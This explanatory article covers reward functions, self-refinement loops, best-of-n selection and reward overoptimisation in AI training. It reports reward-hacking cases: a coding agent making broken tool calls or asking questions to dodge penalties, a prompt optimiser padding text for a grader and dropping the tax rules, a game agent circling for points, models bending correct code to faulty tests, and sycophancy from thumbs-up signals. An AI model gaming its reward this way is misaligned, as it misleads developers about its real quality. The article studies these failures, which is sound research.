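# Improving AI outputs against a reward function, and what goes wrong when the reward is tuned from user trust

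## Two loops: improving the output and adjusting the reward

Developers improve many AI systems by repeatedly scoring their outputs. The system produces something, such as a reply, a piece of code or a move in a game. A rule or a second model scores it, and a procedure then changes the system so that later outputs score higher. Developers train chatbots first on a large body of text, then on scores that stand in for what people want from an assistant. This second stage shapes much of the way chatbots respond to users.

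Users now supply part of those scores. They click a thumbs-up, keep or delete the code an assistant wrote, and come back the next day or don't. Companies record this behaviour and use it to revise the scoring, which changes what the system learns to do. Some researchers also include users' trust in the score, though they measure "trust" in several quite different ways. This practice is documented mainly in robotics. Companies' publications about their own products cover ratings, reactions and usage.

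### Reward, proxy, policy and distance

A *reward function* is a rule that gives each of a system's outputs a number, which developers then try to make the system increase. For example, a customer-support assistant for an internet provider might get one point when the customer clicks "this solved my problem" and zero otherwise. When a system acts many times in a row, as a game player does, the goal is to increase the total reward over the whole run, usually with later rewards counting for less.

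The provider wants the connection to work but cannot easily observe whether it does, so it uses the click as a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real goal. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue that a quantity counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true goal across the behaviour of some starting system. The click meets this condition if, among the replies the assistant gives today, those that earn clicks tend to be those that fix connections. This does not show whether the correlation would hold for replies the assistant might give after months of training.

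The system chooses outputs according to a *policy*, which gives the probability of each possible output for a given input. For example, if a user reports that their connection drops every evening, the assistant might suggest restarting the router half the time and a line test the other half.

Training shifts those probabilities, and *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far. For each possible output, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average these logarithms using the new probabilities as weights:

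KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

Here π is the new policy, π₀ is the old one and y runs over the outputs. If the support assistant moves from 50–50 to 90–10 in favour of the restart, the divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37. If the policy doesn't change, the divergence is zero. Developers often subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward during training to keep the policy near its starting point. But the size of the divergence is a poor measure of how dangerous a change is. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that a policy can move a long way in directions that affect neither score nor quality, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially.

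### The inner loop and the outer loop

The inner loop holds the score fixed and changes the outputs. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, the responses are rated according to a set of reward signals, and the model is updated to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. People cannot rate as many responses as training needs, so the rating usually comes at least partly from a *reward model*, a second model that learns from human judgments to predict the score an output would get. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard recipe, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in three stages. Developers fine-tune a model on good examples, train a reward model on people's comparisons between responses, and optimise the policy against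 that reward model, usually with a KL penalty.

In the outer loop, developers change the score. They collect new judgments of the current system's outputs, retrain the reward model or reweight the signals, and run the inner loop again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes a round as collecting preferences, training the reward model and optimising the policy, with the next round starting from the result.

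Repeating the outer loop partly corrects a weakness of the inner one. When a mediocre policy generates the training data, the reward model sees few excellent responses and has trouble telling them apart. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) proposed filling that gap with comparisons from the improved policy, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models to ones trained on a fixed dataset. But repeating the loop also changes what the policy is optimized for. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists "co-adaptation", in which the policy and the evaluator adjust to each other, among the forces behind misleading scores. After a few rounds, a higher score alone isn't enough to tell whether the assistant has improved or the scorer has become more lenient.

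The two loops run at very different speeds. During training, the inner loop runs once per batch of prompts, and a system that writes several candidates and returns the best one completes it within a single request. The inner loop is slower when it relies on live users, because the developers must release a model and wait for people to react. Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, reports needing 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a new version of Tab, its autocomplete model, and collect the data for the next training step. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the full cycle for Composer, the company's coding agent, takes about five hours, including a run through test suites to catch regressions.

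Outer loops take days to months. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that developers of earlier chatbots typically repeated RLHF weekly, using new preferences from crowdworkers. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's social chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In each cycle, the developers gather data from the deployed model, retrain the reward models, use their scores to retrain the chat model and pick a version to deploy next. The paper gives two different end dates for the work, which put the pace at one version every four to six weeks. OpenAI reported five major updates to GPT‑4o in roughly a year, each with new post-training. The company constantly experiments with new reward signals. In April 2025 it released an update that added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down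 clicks, and it withdrew the update within days.

Composer's training uses both loops. The five-hour cycle applies a fixed rule that turns user responses into rewards, and the engineers change the rule when they find a fault in it. At first, they discarded every example in which Composer issued an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file or run a command. Composer could therefore avoid a penalty by making a broken call on a task it was likely to fail, and it learned to do so. The engineers then began to count broken calls as failures. A second fault appeared later. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so Composer could avoid a risky edit by asking the user a clarifying question instead. The rate of editing fell steeply until Jackson and colleagues noticed the drop in their monitoring and changed the reward again.

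They find this somewhat reassuring because they argue that real users trying to get work done will expose a cheat that a simulated benchmark would record as a higher score. They acknowledge that this holds only as far as the reward captures what users want. In both incidents the reward failed to capture that, and an engineer had to notice the problem.

### Weights, selection and text

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), a single-author theoretical preprint, distinguishes three places where optimisation can act: the model's weights, the selection among candidate outputs, and the text the model reads before it answers. Only the first changes the model. The distinction matters mostly because the three have different lasting effects.

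Changing a model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, produces a new model. Every later customer of the support assistant gets the changed behaviour, and nobody can tell from the numbers how the behaviour has changed.

Selection does not change the model. In *best-of-n*, the simplest form, the system draws n candidate replies and returns the one with the highest score. If the provider switches off the scorer and the selection procedure, the original assistant returns. While selection runs, though, the customer's replies come from a different policy. Its KL divergence from the original is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for 16 candidates and 5.9 for a thousand. This distance grows slowly with n, but the chance of drawing a rare reply that the scorer badly overrates grows much faster, since each extra candidate could be such a reply.

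Text covers instructions, worked examples and stored memory. A revised prompt is saved as a file that the system applies to every later input. A developer can read it, compare it with last week's version and restore the old one. Its effect is still hard to predict from reading it. Wahi notes that a one-line instruction can change behaviour a great deal, while a long addition may do very little. Revising an answer within a single conversation affects only that answer, unless somebody saves the lesson into a shared prompt.

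Errors in a score can do damage even when the model's weights don't change. *COBALT* (2026) tested language models on coding tasks in which some of the test cases were wrong. The models could edit only their own programs, not the tests, so they should have kept a correct program when a faulty test rejected it. Even the latest models often changed their code to fit the bad feedback instead.

Real products combine the three. A prompt can make a flawed kind of reply more common, selection can then favour it, and if the developers train on the selected replies, the flaw ends up in the weights. Wahi therefore recommends testing the combined system even if each part has passed its own test. He declines to rank the three by safety, because which one does the most harm depends on where the score's errors lie.

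### When the score and the work part company

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). Strathern wrote the shorter version in circulation, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in 1997 (Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, *Goodhart's Law*).

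Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which the relationship between clicks and repairs can fail, and all four can affect the support assistant. First, any noisy measure favours luck as well as merit, so the replies with the most clicks will include some that happened to reach cheerful customers. Second, clicks may track repairs among ordinary replies but not among unusual ones, such as a reply written to beg for a click. Third, the provider may act on the measure directly, for example by enlarging the button, which raises the click count without fixing any routers. Fourth, someone with other aims may interfere, as a contractor paid per click would have every reason to do.

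*Reward hacking* happens when optimisation finds such gaps. The term here means raising the score by exploiting its errors, without making the improvement the score was meant to measure. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a classic example, an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress round it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets repeatedly as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players without having to finish the race. OpenAI suggested at the time that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented this. Developers did go on to use human feedback, which became the next proxy.

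A score can disagree with quality without being hacked. Suppose the support assistant's scorer gives every reply half a point too much. Every score is wrong, but the error does no harm because the replies are still in the right order. Wahi uses this case to show that an inaccurate proxy need not misdirect optimisation.

Optimising against a score goes wrong when the score rises but quality does not. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a case from a system for reviewing contracts and compliance documents, where one language model graded another's explanations. An automatic optimiser rewrote the explaining model's prompt so that every explanation opened with boilerplate full of words the grader scored highly. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but precision in finding actual defects did not change.

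Worse, the score can rise while quality falls. In the same project, a software bug labelled an agreement as compliant although it lacked mandatory tax clauses. The system had correctly flagged the omission, but the grader marked the flag as an error, and the optimiser removed the tax rules from the prompt. The system then matched the labels more often but got worse at checking compliance. These figures come from single runs on small test suites, reported by the person who ran them, so they show that such things happen but are weak evidence of how often.

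*Overoptimisation* describes how the same problem develops over time. It means optimising a proxy past the point where true quality stops rising or starts to fall. It is easy to miss because quality often improves at first.

Formal definitions of reward hacking differ. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy hackable if it and the true reward rank any two policies in opposite orders. Their example is a robot that should clean three rooms of equal value but gets credit only for the attic. Cleaning the attic alone earns more credit than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, but is worth half as much. By this standard nearly every proxy is hackable. If all randomised policies are allowed, the only exceptions are proxies that rank policies exactly as the true reward does and proxies that give every policy the same value. Skalse and colleagues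 concede that the definition is conservative, since a proxy counts as hackable even if training would never replace the better policy with the worse one. Laidlaw and colleagues instead define reward hacking by its outcome, as optimising a correlated proxy in a way that leaves true reward lower than it was under the starting policy. The contract reviewer whose precision did not change would not count under their definition, though it does under the working definition above.

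A toy calculation in Wahi's theoretical paper shows how much the choice matters. It uses five possible outputs with stated probabilities, true values and scores, and no language model. The score looks excellent at the start, with a correlation with true value of about 0.93. Its main defect is that it greatly overrates two rare outputs. The worse of these has a true value of 0.1 but gets the top score of 1.0, and it turns up once in 200 draws. Average true value begins at 0.31. A stand-in for training raises it to 0.67 and then, under more pressure, lowers it to 0.40. This is overoptimisation, but the result is still better than the start, so a developer who compared only the first and last versions would report a success. Best-of-n raises average true value to 0.68, but it then falls towards 0.10 as the number of candidates grows towards 4,096. By then the worst-judged output is almost certain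 to be among the candidates, and it is selected whenever it appears because it has the top score.

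## How a self-refinement loop scores and revises an output

In *self-refinement*, a language model applies the inner loop to a single piece of work. It writes a draft, a scorer grades the draft, and the model revises it using the grade and any comments. The weights stay the same throughout. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, gave the method its standard form, in which one model drafts, comments and revises under three different prompts. The steps are:

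1. Give the model the task and take its first draft.
2. Give the scorer the task and the latest draft. The scorer returns a number, written comments or both.
3. Stop if the score is high enough, if the comments find nothing to fix, or if the loop has used up its rounds.
4. Otherwise, give the model the task, all the drafts so far and the comments on them. Take a new draft and go back to step 2.
5. After stopping, return the draft with the highest score, or simply the latest one.

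Madaan and colleagues allowed at most four rounds and normally returned the latest draft. In tasks such as inventing acronyms, a revision could improve one quality and worsen another, so the model scored each quality separately to help decide which version to keep.

Specific comments work better than vague ones. When ChatGPT rewrote passages to express the opposite feeling, the loop scored 43.2 with comments that named a phrase and a change to make, 31.2 with general advice, and 0 with no comments. Comments mattered much less when the task was to make programs run faster. The loop sped up 27.5 percent of programs with specific comments and 24.8 percent with none.

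### One reply through three rounds

Suppose a customer writes to the internet provider's support assistant, "My connection drops every evening at about eight." A judge gives each reply one to five points for fit to the problem, for a usable next step and for brevity. An imaginary run might go like this:

| Draft | Fit | Next step | Brevity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Sorry about that. Please restart your router." | 2 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
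| 2. "As it drops at the same time each evening, try a cable instead of wifi tonight. If the cable works, switch your router to another wifi channel." | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| 3. "We're so sorry for the trouble this has caused. Evening dropouts can have many causes, including neighbours' networks. Try a cable tonight. If it works, switch your router to another wifi channel. If it drops too, tell us and we'll test the line." | 5 | 5 | 2 | 12 |

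The judge comments that the restart suggested in draft 1 has nothing to do with the evening pattern, and that draft 2 doesn't tell the customer what to do if the cable connection drops as well. Draft 3 fixes this but adds a long apology and some background. Its score is lower than draft 2's, so the loop stops. It then sends draft 2 if it keeps the highest-scoring version, or draft 3 if it returns the latest. The customer might well be better off with draft 3, since it is the only one that could lead to a line test.

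Suppose the real cause is a damaged cable in the street. The judge reads only the message and the reply, so its scores don't depend on the cable's condition, and more rounds with the same judge won't uncover the fault. A line test would uncover it if someone ran the test and added the result to the comments.

### Variants of the loop

*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a technical overview, sorts refinement loops by whether the feedback comes from the model itself or from an outside source such as a critic model, an environment or a verifier. Using the same model to write and judge is the simplest arrangement, but the model may overlook its own mistakes. In *Self-Refine*, ChatGPT's feedback on 94 percent of its maths answers was that everything looked good.

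A separate judge may be a second copy of the same model with its own instructions. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used this arrangement in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* to edit college application essays over five rounds. The judge and the writer both had a rubric covering conventions, depth, detail and style, with scored sample essays to anchor the ten-point scale. Even so, GPT-3.5's scores rose without a matching rise in human ratings. The judge can also be a stronger model, if the writer can use its feedback. In *FinLFQA* (2025), a test of long answers to financial questions, feedback from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model improved the answers of a 3-billion-parameter model but not those of a 1-billion-parameter one.

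*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) carries written lessons from one attempt to the next. It divides the work between an actor, an evaluator that scores the whole attempt, and a third model that reads a failed attempt and writes down what to do differently. The prompt for the next attempt includes the last one to three of these notes. In one simulated household, an agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug first, then went looking for the lamp, and failed the task. It then noted that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it should go there first, and its second attempt succeeded.

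Reflexion completed 130 of 134 such household tasks. Its evaluator was a crude rule that counted an attempt as stuck if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. But on a simulated shopping site, the agent's notes didn't help, and Shinn and colleagues stopped the experiment after four trials without improvement.

Sampling and selection involves no revision. The system generates several answers and keeps either the highest-scoring one (best-of-n) or the most common one (majority voting). Majority voting is a good baseline for refinement because it needs no scorer. Both methods use extra calls to the model, so a fair comparison gives them the same number. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compares majority voting with debate, in which copies of GPT-3.5 criticised each other's solutions to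 school maths problems. When both methods used nine responses, debate solved 83.0 percent of the problems and majority voting solved 88.2 percent.

Another variant revises the prompt, so any improvement carries over to later inputs. GEPA, a system by Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), starts with a short prompt and runs it on a small batch of tasks. A feedback function returns a score and the text it is based on, such as compiler errors or the rubric items an answer failed. A language model reads all this and writes a new prompt. If the new prompt scores higher on the same batch, GEPA adds it to a pool of candidates and tests it on a separate validation set. At the end, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average score on that set.

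GEPA chooses which candidate to revise at random from those that hold the top score on at least one validation task, favouring those that lead on more tasks. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, this raised the average score by 12.44 points, while always revising the candidate with the best overall score raised it by 6.05. The resulting prompts can be detailed. For a system that searches twice to answer a question, the initial prompt only asked for a search query. The final prompt included advice to search for the whole region if the question was about the region but the first search had found the population of a small parish.

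Across six tasks, GEPA averaged 54.85 with Qwen3 8B, compared with 45.23 for the original prompts. Reinforcement learning on the model's weights averaged 48.91 and needed 24,000 trial runs per task, while GEPA needed roughly 1,800 to 7,100. Reinforcement learning still did better on competition maths, scoring 38 to GEPA's 32. Wahi also cites studies in which simpler prompt search or weight training did better on some tasks, so we can't tell from the averages which method is better in general.

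Self-rewarding training uses a model's own judgments to update its weights. The model writes several answers to a prompt, grades them as an LLM judge and trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The improved model then repeats the cycle. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues ran three iterations on Llama 2 70B and found that both its answers and its grading improved. The resulting model beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an earlier GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard that also uses a language model as judge. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that existing versions of the method do poorly on mathematics and proposes grading each step of a solution.

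### What each scorer can detect

All these variants depend on the scorer. The four common types check different things:

| Scorer | What it checks | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Executable tests | Whether a program gives the expected results on chosen inputs | Failures on other inputs, poor readability, mistakes in the tests |
| Exact match to a reference | Whether the final answer equals a stored one | Correct answers in other words, bad reasoning behind a right answer |
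| LLM judge with a rubric | Qualities that the rubric names and the text shows | Facts missing from both the text and the judge's knowledge, errors that look convincing |
| Learned reward model | Patterns that went with people's preferences in the training data | People's reasons, and quality in unfamiliar kinds of answer |

A test runs the program, so it doesn't matter how convincing the code looks, but poor tests can still give the wrong result. Reflexion's coding agent wrote its own tests, up to six per problem, and submitted a program as soon as it passed them all. Among the Python programs that passed, 1.4 percent were wrong on HumanEval, a standard set of coding problems, and 16.3 percent were wrong on another set, MBPP. Reflexion raised accuracy on HumanEval from 80 to 91 percent but lowered it on MBPP from 80 to 77 percent. A test that wrongly rejects good code does less harm in principle,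 because the agent can recognise the bad test and keep its program, although the models in *COBALT* often changed the program instead.

Exact matching takes little compute and is hard to dispute, but it requires a known answer. It therefore suits training and benchmarks better than everyday use, where the user usually doesn't have the answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) add in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that rule-based checks often give a verdict only at the end of a long solution, so the system gets little information about where it went wrong.

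LLM judges can grade work that has no single right answer. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reproduces an additive five-point rubric for self-rewarding training. The first three points are for being relevant, addressing a substantial part of the question, and answering its basic elements in a useful way. Other judges use yes-or-no checklists. In *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1 grades responses using an average of 9.9 such questions per problem. Six experts with doctorates reviewed a sample of 854 questions and judged 96.1 percent appropriate. Their review is good evidence that the questions are sound, but it did not test how accurately GPT-4.1 answers them.

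The comparisons that train a reward model may come from paid annotators or, in some products, from users' reactions. The standard *Bradley–Terry* formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two responses. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 82 percent of the time. Training adjusts the model to reduce a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. If the person chose A, the penalty is −ln 0.82, or about 0.20. If the person chose B, it is −ln 0.18, or about 1.70, and training raises B's score relative to A's.

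The prediction and the penalty depend only on the difference between the two scores. Adding ten points to both scores changes neither, so a score of 2.0 has no fixed meaning by itself. A refinement loop can use such scores to choose between two drafts, but a rule like "stop at 2.0" needs a separate check of how good a draft with that score is.

Reward models can score a whole solution or each step, and can output only a number or write a critique first. Liu and colleagues find that many of them, especially those that output only a number, become unreliable when the subject, difficulty or format of the answers differs from their training data. They also warn that a reward model can accurately pick the better of two responses on a benchmark but still do badly at picking the best of many.

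### When refinement improves results

Early results varied by task. In *Self-Refine*, evaluators preferred GPT-4's refined dialogue replies to its first drafts in 74.6 percent of comparisons. On a task that required a sentence containing 20 to 30 given concepts, GPT-4's score rose from 15 to 45, but on school maths it rose only from 92.9 to 93.1. Across the three models tested, most of the improvement came early. Scores on the sentence task rose from 29.0 to 40.3 in the first round and reached 49.7 after the third.

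Huang and colleagues then found that models of the time often made their reasoning worse when they tried to correct it unaided. On a sample of 200 school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5 percent to 91.5 after one round of correction and 89.0 after two. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8 percent to 38.1 after one round. Earlier studies had reported gains on the same benchmarks, but they had used the correct answers to decide when to stop. Only wrong answers were revised, so accuracy could not fall. With this method, GPT-4 reached 97.5 percent on the maths problems and GPT-3.5 reached 89.7 percent on the multiple-choice questions.

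Huang and colleagues also questioned the sentence task, because the comments in *Self-Refine* gave the model clearer instructions than the original prompt did. When they put those instructions into the first prompt, GPT-3.5's first drafts scored 81.8, and refinement lowered the score to 75.1. The apparent improvement in *Self-Refine* therefore came at least partly from giving the model clearer instructions after the first draft, when they could have been in the original prompt.

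Newer models reason at length before they answer, and many check their work as they go. Lee and colleagues tested whether this helps models refine their answers, using 34 models and 1,000 problems in fields including law, maths and the humanities. A response passed only if it met every item on its checklist. Over five turns of unaided refinement, the models' pass rates changed by between −2.5 and +2.6 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest pass rate, at 31.3 percent. Most models stopped on their own around the third or fourth turn. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, cut its reasoning by about 70 percent after the first turn and mostly confirmed what it had already written.

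Scores rose sharply when the feedback listed the checklist items a model had failed. Claude Opus 4.1 went from 18.7 to 98.4 percent in five turns. Eleven of the 34 models passed 90 percent, including nine proprietary reasoning models, but GPT-5 reached only 79.0 percent and the smallest models stayed below 50 percent.

*RefineBench* tested models from 2025 and earlier, and newer ones may do better. But *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) found substantial gains without outside feedback on a different kind of task. Five models had to find true-or-false values that satisfied every condition in a logical formula, a problem whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. A second pass removed about 66 percent of the errors on average, and no model changed more than 2.1 percent of its answers from right to wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 75.6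 to 93.6 percent correct.

The gains were smaller on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, where every model improved but only two gains were statistically significant. On the exam and on a benchmark of varied reasoning tasks, up to 13.25 percent of answers went from right to wrong. Within the reasoning benchmark, a second pass tended to help more on the parts where two other models rated answers as easier for a model to check (rank correlation 0.65). Claude Haiku 4.5 got worse at Codenames, a word-association game with no simple test of a good clue, and replaced its first clue about 99 percent of the time.

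These results still don't show that refinement is the best use of the extra computation. Stav and colleagues compared a second pass with a single answer and left voting over several answers for future work. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that one Claude model detected only 10.1 percent of its errors but corrected 29.1 percent. Some of the corrections may have come just from trying again, which is a reason to compare refinement with voting. The correction rate fell to 12.8 percent when the model was pointed to where it thought the error was.

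### What outside information adds

In a variation on *RefineBench*, Gemini 2.5 Pro ended at 31.3 percent with no guidance, 75.8 percent when given the checklist but not its results, and 94.7 percent when given feedback on which items it had failed. Much of the problem was therefore missing information about what a good answer had to contain. The test favors feedback because the same checklist supplied both the comments and the final score, and few users could describe what they want so completely.

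The logic puzzles fit this explanation, even though nobody supplied outside feedback. The formula states every condition, so the model has what it needs to check its answer. An essay prompt or a customer's complaint usually leaves out much of what would make a response good. For such work, the evidence favours improving the check before adding more rounds. *FinLFQA* supports this, reporting that refinement using only a model's own feedback lowered the results of every model tested.

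Outside feedback can also contain too little information to fix an output. Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-4o write programs for a specialised AMD chip and revise them up to ten times, using compiler errors and performance measurements. The programs used an average of 4.25 percent of the chip's vector-processing capacity. The errors showed that something was wrong, but GPT-4o apparently lacked the information about the chip needed to fix it. Adding passages from technical manuals raised the figure to 16.33 percent. GEPA, whose feedback function could look up the manual sections relevant to each failure, reached 30.52 percent, though Agrawal and colleagues describe these results as early.

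Reflexion tested GPT-4 on 50 difficult problems in the programming language Rust. The loop helped only when it combined tests, which check whether a program is correct, with written lessons, which explain its errors. GPT-4 solved 60 percent of the problems without the loop. With lessons but no tests, it solved 52 percent, because it could not identify programs that were already correct and kept making harmful edits. With tests but no lessons, it stayed at 60 percent. With both, it solved 68 percent.

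Good feedback on one part of a task doesn't necessarily improve the rest. When Lee and colleagues gave models only half of each checklist as feedback, the models handled those items well but struggled with the other half. Whoever writes the rubric or the tests therefore largely decides which faults the loop will fix.

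## How scores and quality come apart under optimisation

Faults that the scorer can't detect may become more common as optimisation continues, because a reply with a hidden fault sometimes scores higher than a sound one. Best-of-n selection is the simplest example.

### A best-of-n example

Suppose 60 percent of the support assistant's drafts give the right diagnosis, and the scorer gives each 0.8. Another 35 percent are plainly wrong and score 0.3. The remaining 5 percent are wrong but convincing, perhaps because they name a specific fault and a firm repair time, and score 0.95. The system generates n drafts and sends the one with the highest score.

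The customer gets a correct reply if the batch contains no convincing error and at least one correct draft. The chance of avoiding every convincing error is 0.95^n. That includes batches in which every draft is plainly wrong, which have probability 0.35^n, so:

P(correct) = 0.95^n − 0.35^n

| Drafts (n) | Chance of a correct reply | Average score of the reply sent | Upper limit on KL divergence |
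|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 0.04 | 0.94 | 3.17 |

Going from one draft to three helps because most batches of three contain a correct draft and few contain a convincing error. In only 4 percent of these batches is every draft plainly wrong, so adding more drafts can help little. Each added draft still has a 5 percent chance of being a convincing error. With 64 drafts, about 96 percent of batches contain at least one convincing error, and the system sends one whenever the batch contains it. The average score keeps rising as drafts are added, so a developer who watched only the score would keep adding them.

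If convincing errors are rarer, accuracy declines later, but it still declines. If only 1 percent of drafts were convincing errors and 39 percent were plainly wrong, accuracy would peak at 94 percent with five drafts and fall to 53 percent with 64. Checking ordinary drafts by hand might not reveal the problem, because a sample of 50 would contain no convincing error about 61 percent of the time.

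Real scorers produce the same pattern. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that the accuracy of standard best-of-n on GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths problems, rises and then falls as the number of candidates grows.

### Distance and the fitted curves

The last column of the table uses the upper bound on best-of-n's KL divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n. To derive it, we rank all possible drafts by score and give each a position v from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). A single random draft is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, but the best of n has probability density n·v^(n−1), which is highest near 1. Averaging the logarithm of that density over best-of-n drafts gives the bound.

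The divergence reaches this limit if every draft has its own score and no single draft is likely. Otherwise it is smaller, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives bounds for that case. If we treat the three kinds of draft in the example as three outputs, the actual divergence is 0.31 for three drafts and 2.74 for 64. It can never exceed log 20, or about 3.0, because one original draft in twenty was already a convincing error. A policy can therefore become almost completely wrong while its divergence from the original stays fairly small.

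Gao and colleagues measured how quality changes with this distance in language models. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. They called its scores "gold" and used its preferences to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 models against each proxy and tracked the gold score. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

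Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the initial improvement, and β describes how strongly the decline counteracts it. Both depend on the proxy and the optimisation method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using runs of up to 1,000 candidates, then tested its predictions on a run of up to 60,000.

The formulas imply that under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

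With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n quality peaks at a divergence of 4, which takes about 150 candidates, and loses all its gain at 16, which takes about 24 million. These curves describe averages over many prompts with particular scorers, so selecting among even a few dozen candidates can be less safe than the curve suggests. In the support example, accuracy is already slightly below its starting point at ten drafts.

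Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to get the same improvement, so a safe divergence for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other. Adding a KL penalty to the reward did not raise the gold score reached at a given KL divergence. It had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

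They also used the formula to estimate what the outer loop might add. If developers split the same total distance into k rounds and retrain the reward model before each one, the predicted gold score rises by β·d·log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, which they did not test.

Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that train a model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, and the reinforcement-learning curve fits these methods too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's preferences and found that the curve had half the typical error of a quadratic fit.

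More preference data raises the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling on the true reward that any policy can gain:

Gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality among possible responses, K is the KL divergence the developers allow, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. The proof assumes that quality is normally distributed.

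K limits the gain because a policy close to the original can't concentrate on rare excellent responses. M limits it because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about the others. The lower of the two limits applies, so Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in line with log(pM). A smaller K wastes information, while a larger one risks overoptimisation. If every response were relevant to every prompt, collecting 500 times as much data, 300,000 comparisons instead of 600, would raise the limit set by M by 37 percent, from about 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

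Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, much smaller proxies and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. For each proxy, they recorded the highest true reward reached with any number of candidates. With the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57.1 percent for a straight line in M. A plain logarithm explained 99.0 percent, so the experiment does not distinguish between the two slow-growing formulas. They leave tests with human preferences and trained policies for future work.

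Both sets of experiments use a reward model in place of people, so they measure only the mismatch between two models. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out any mismatch between the labels people give and what they want. Scores built from user feedback have both kinds of mismatch.

### Why an imperfect score need not cause a decline

Scoring errors matter only if they put a wrong draft above the correct ones. Adding the same amount to every score does no harm, because the drafts stay in the same order. Misscoring some drafts more than others can also be harmless. Suppose the scorer gave convincing errors 0.75 instead of 0.95. It would still overrate them badly, but every correct draft would outscore them. The chance of a correct reply from n drafts would then be 1 − 0.4^n, which is 0.94 for three drafts and above 0.999 for 16.

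Random noise in the score also need not lower quality. Gao and colleagues consider a score made up of true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. The expected improvement in quality is then a fixed fraction of the improvement in score:

Fraction = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

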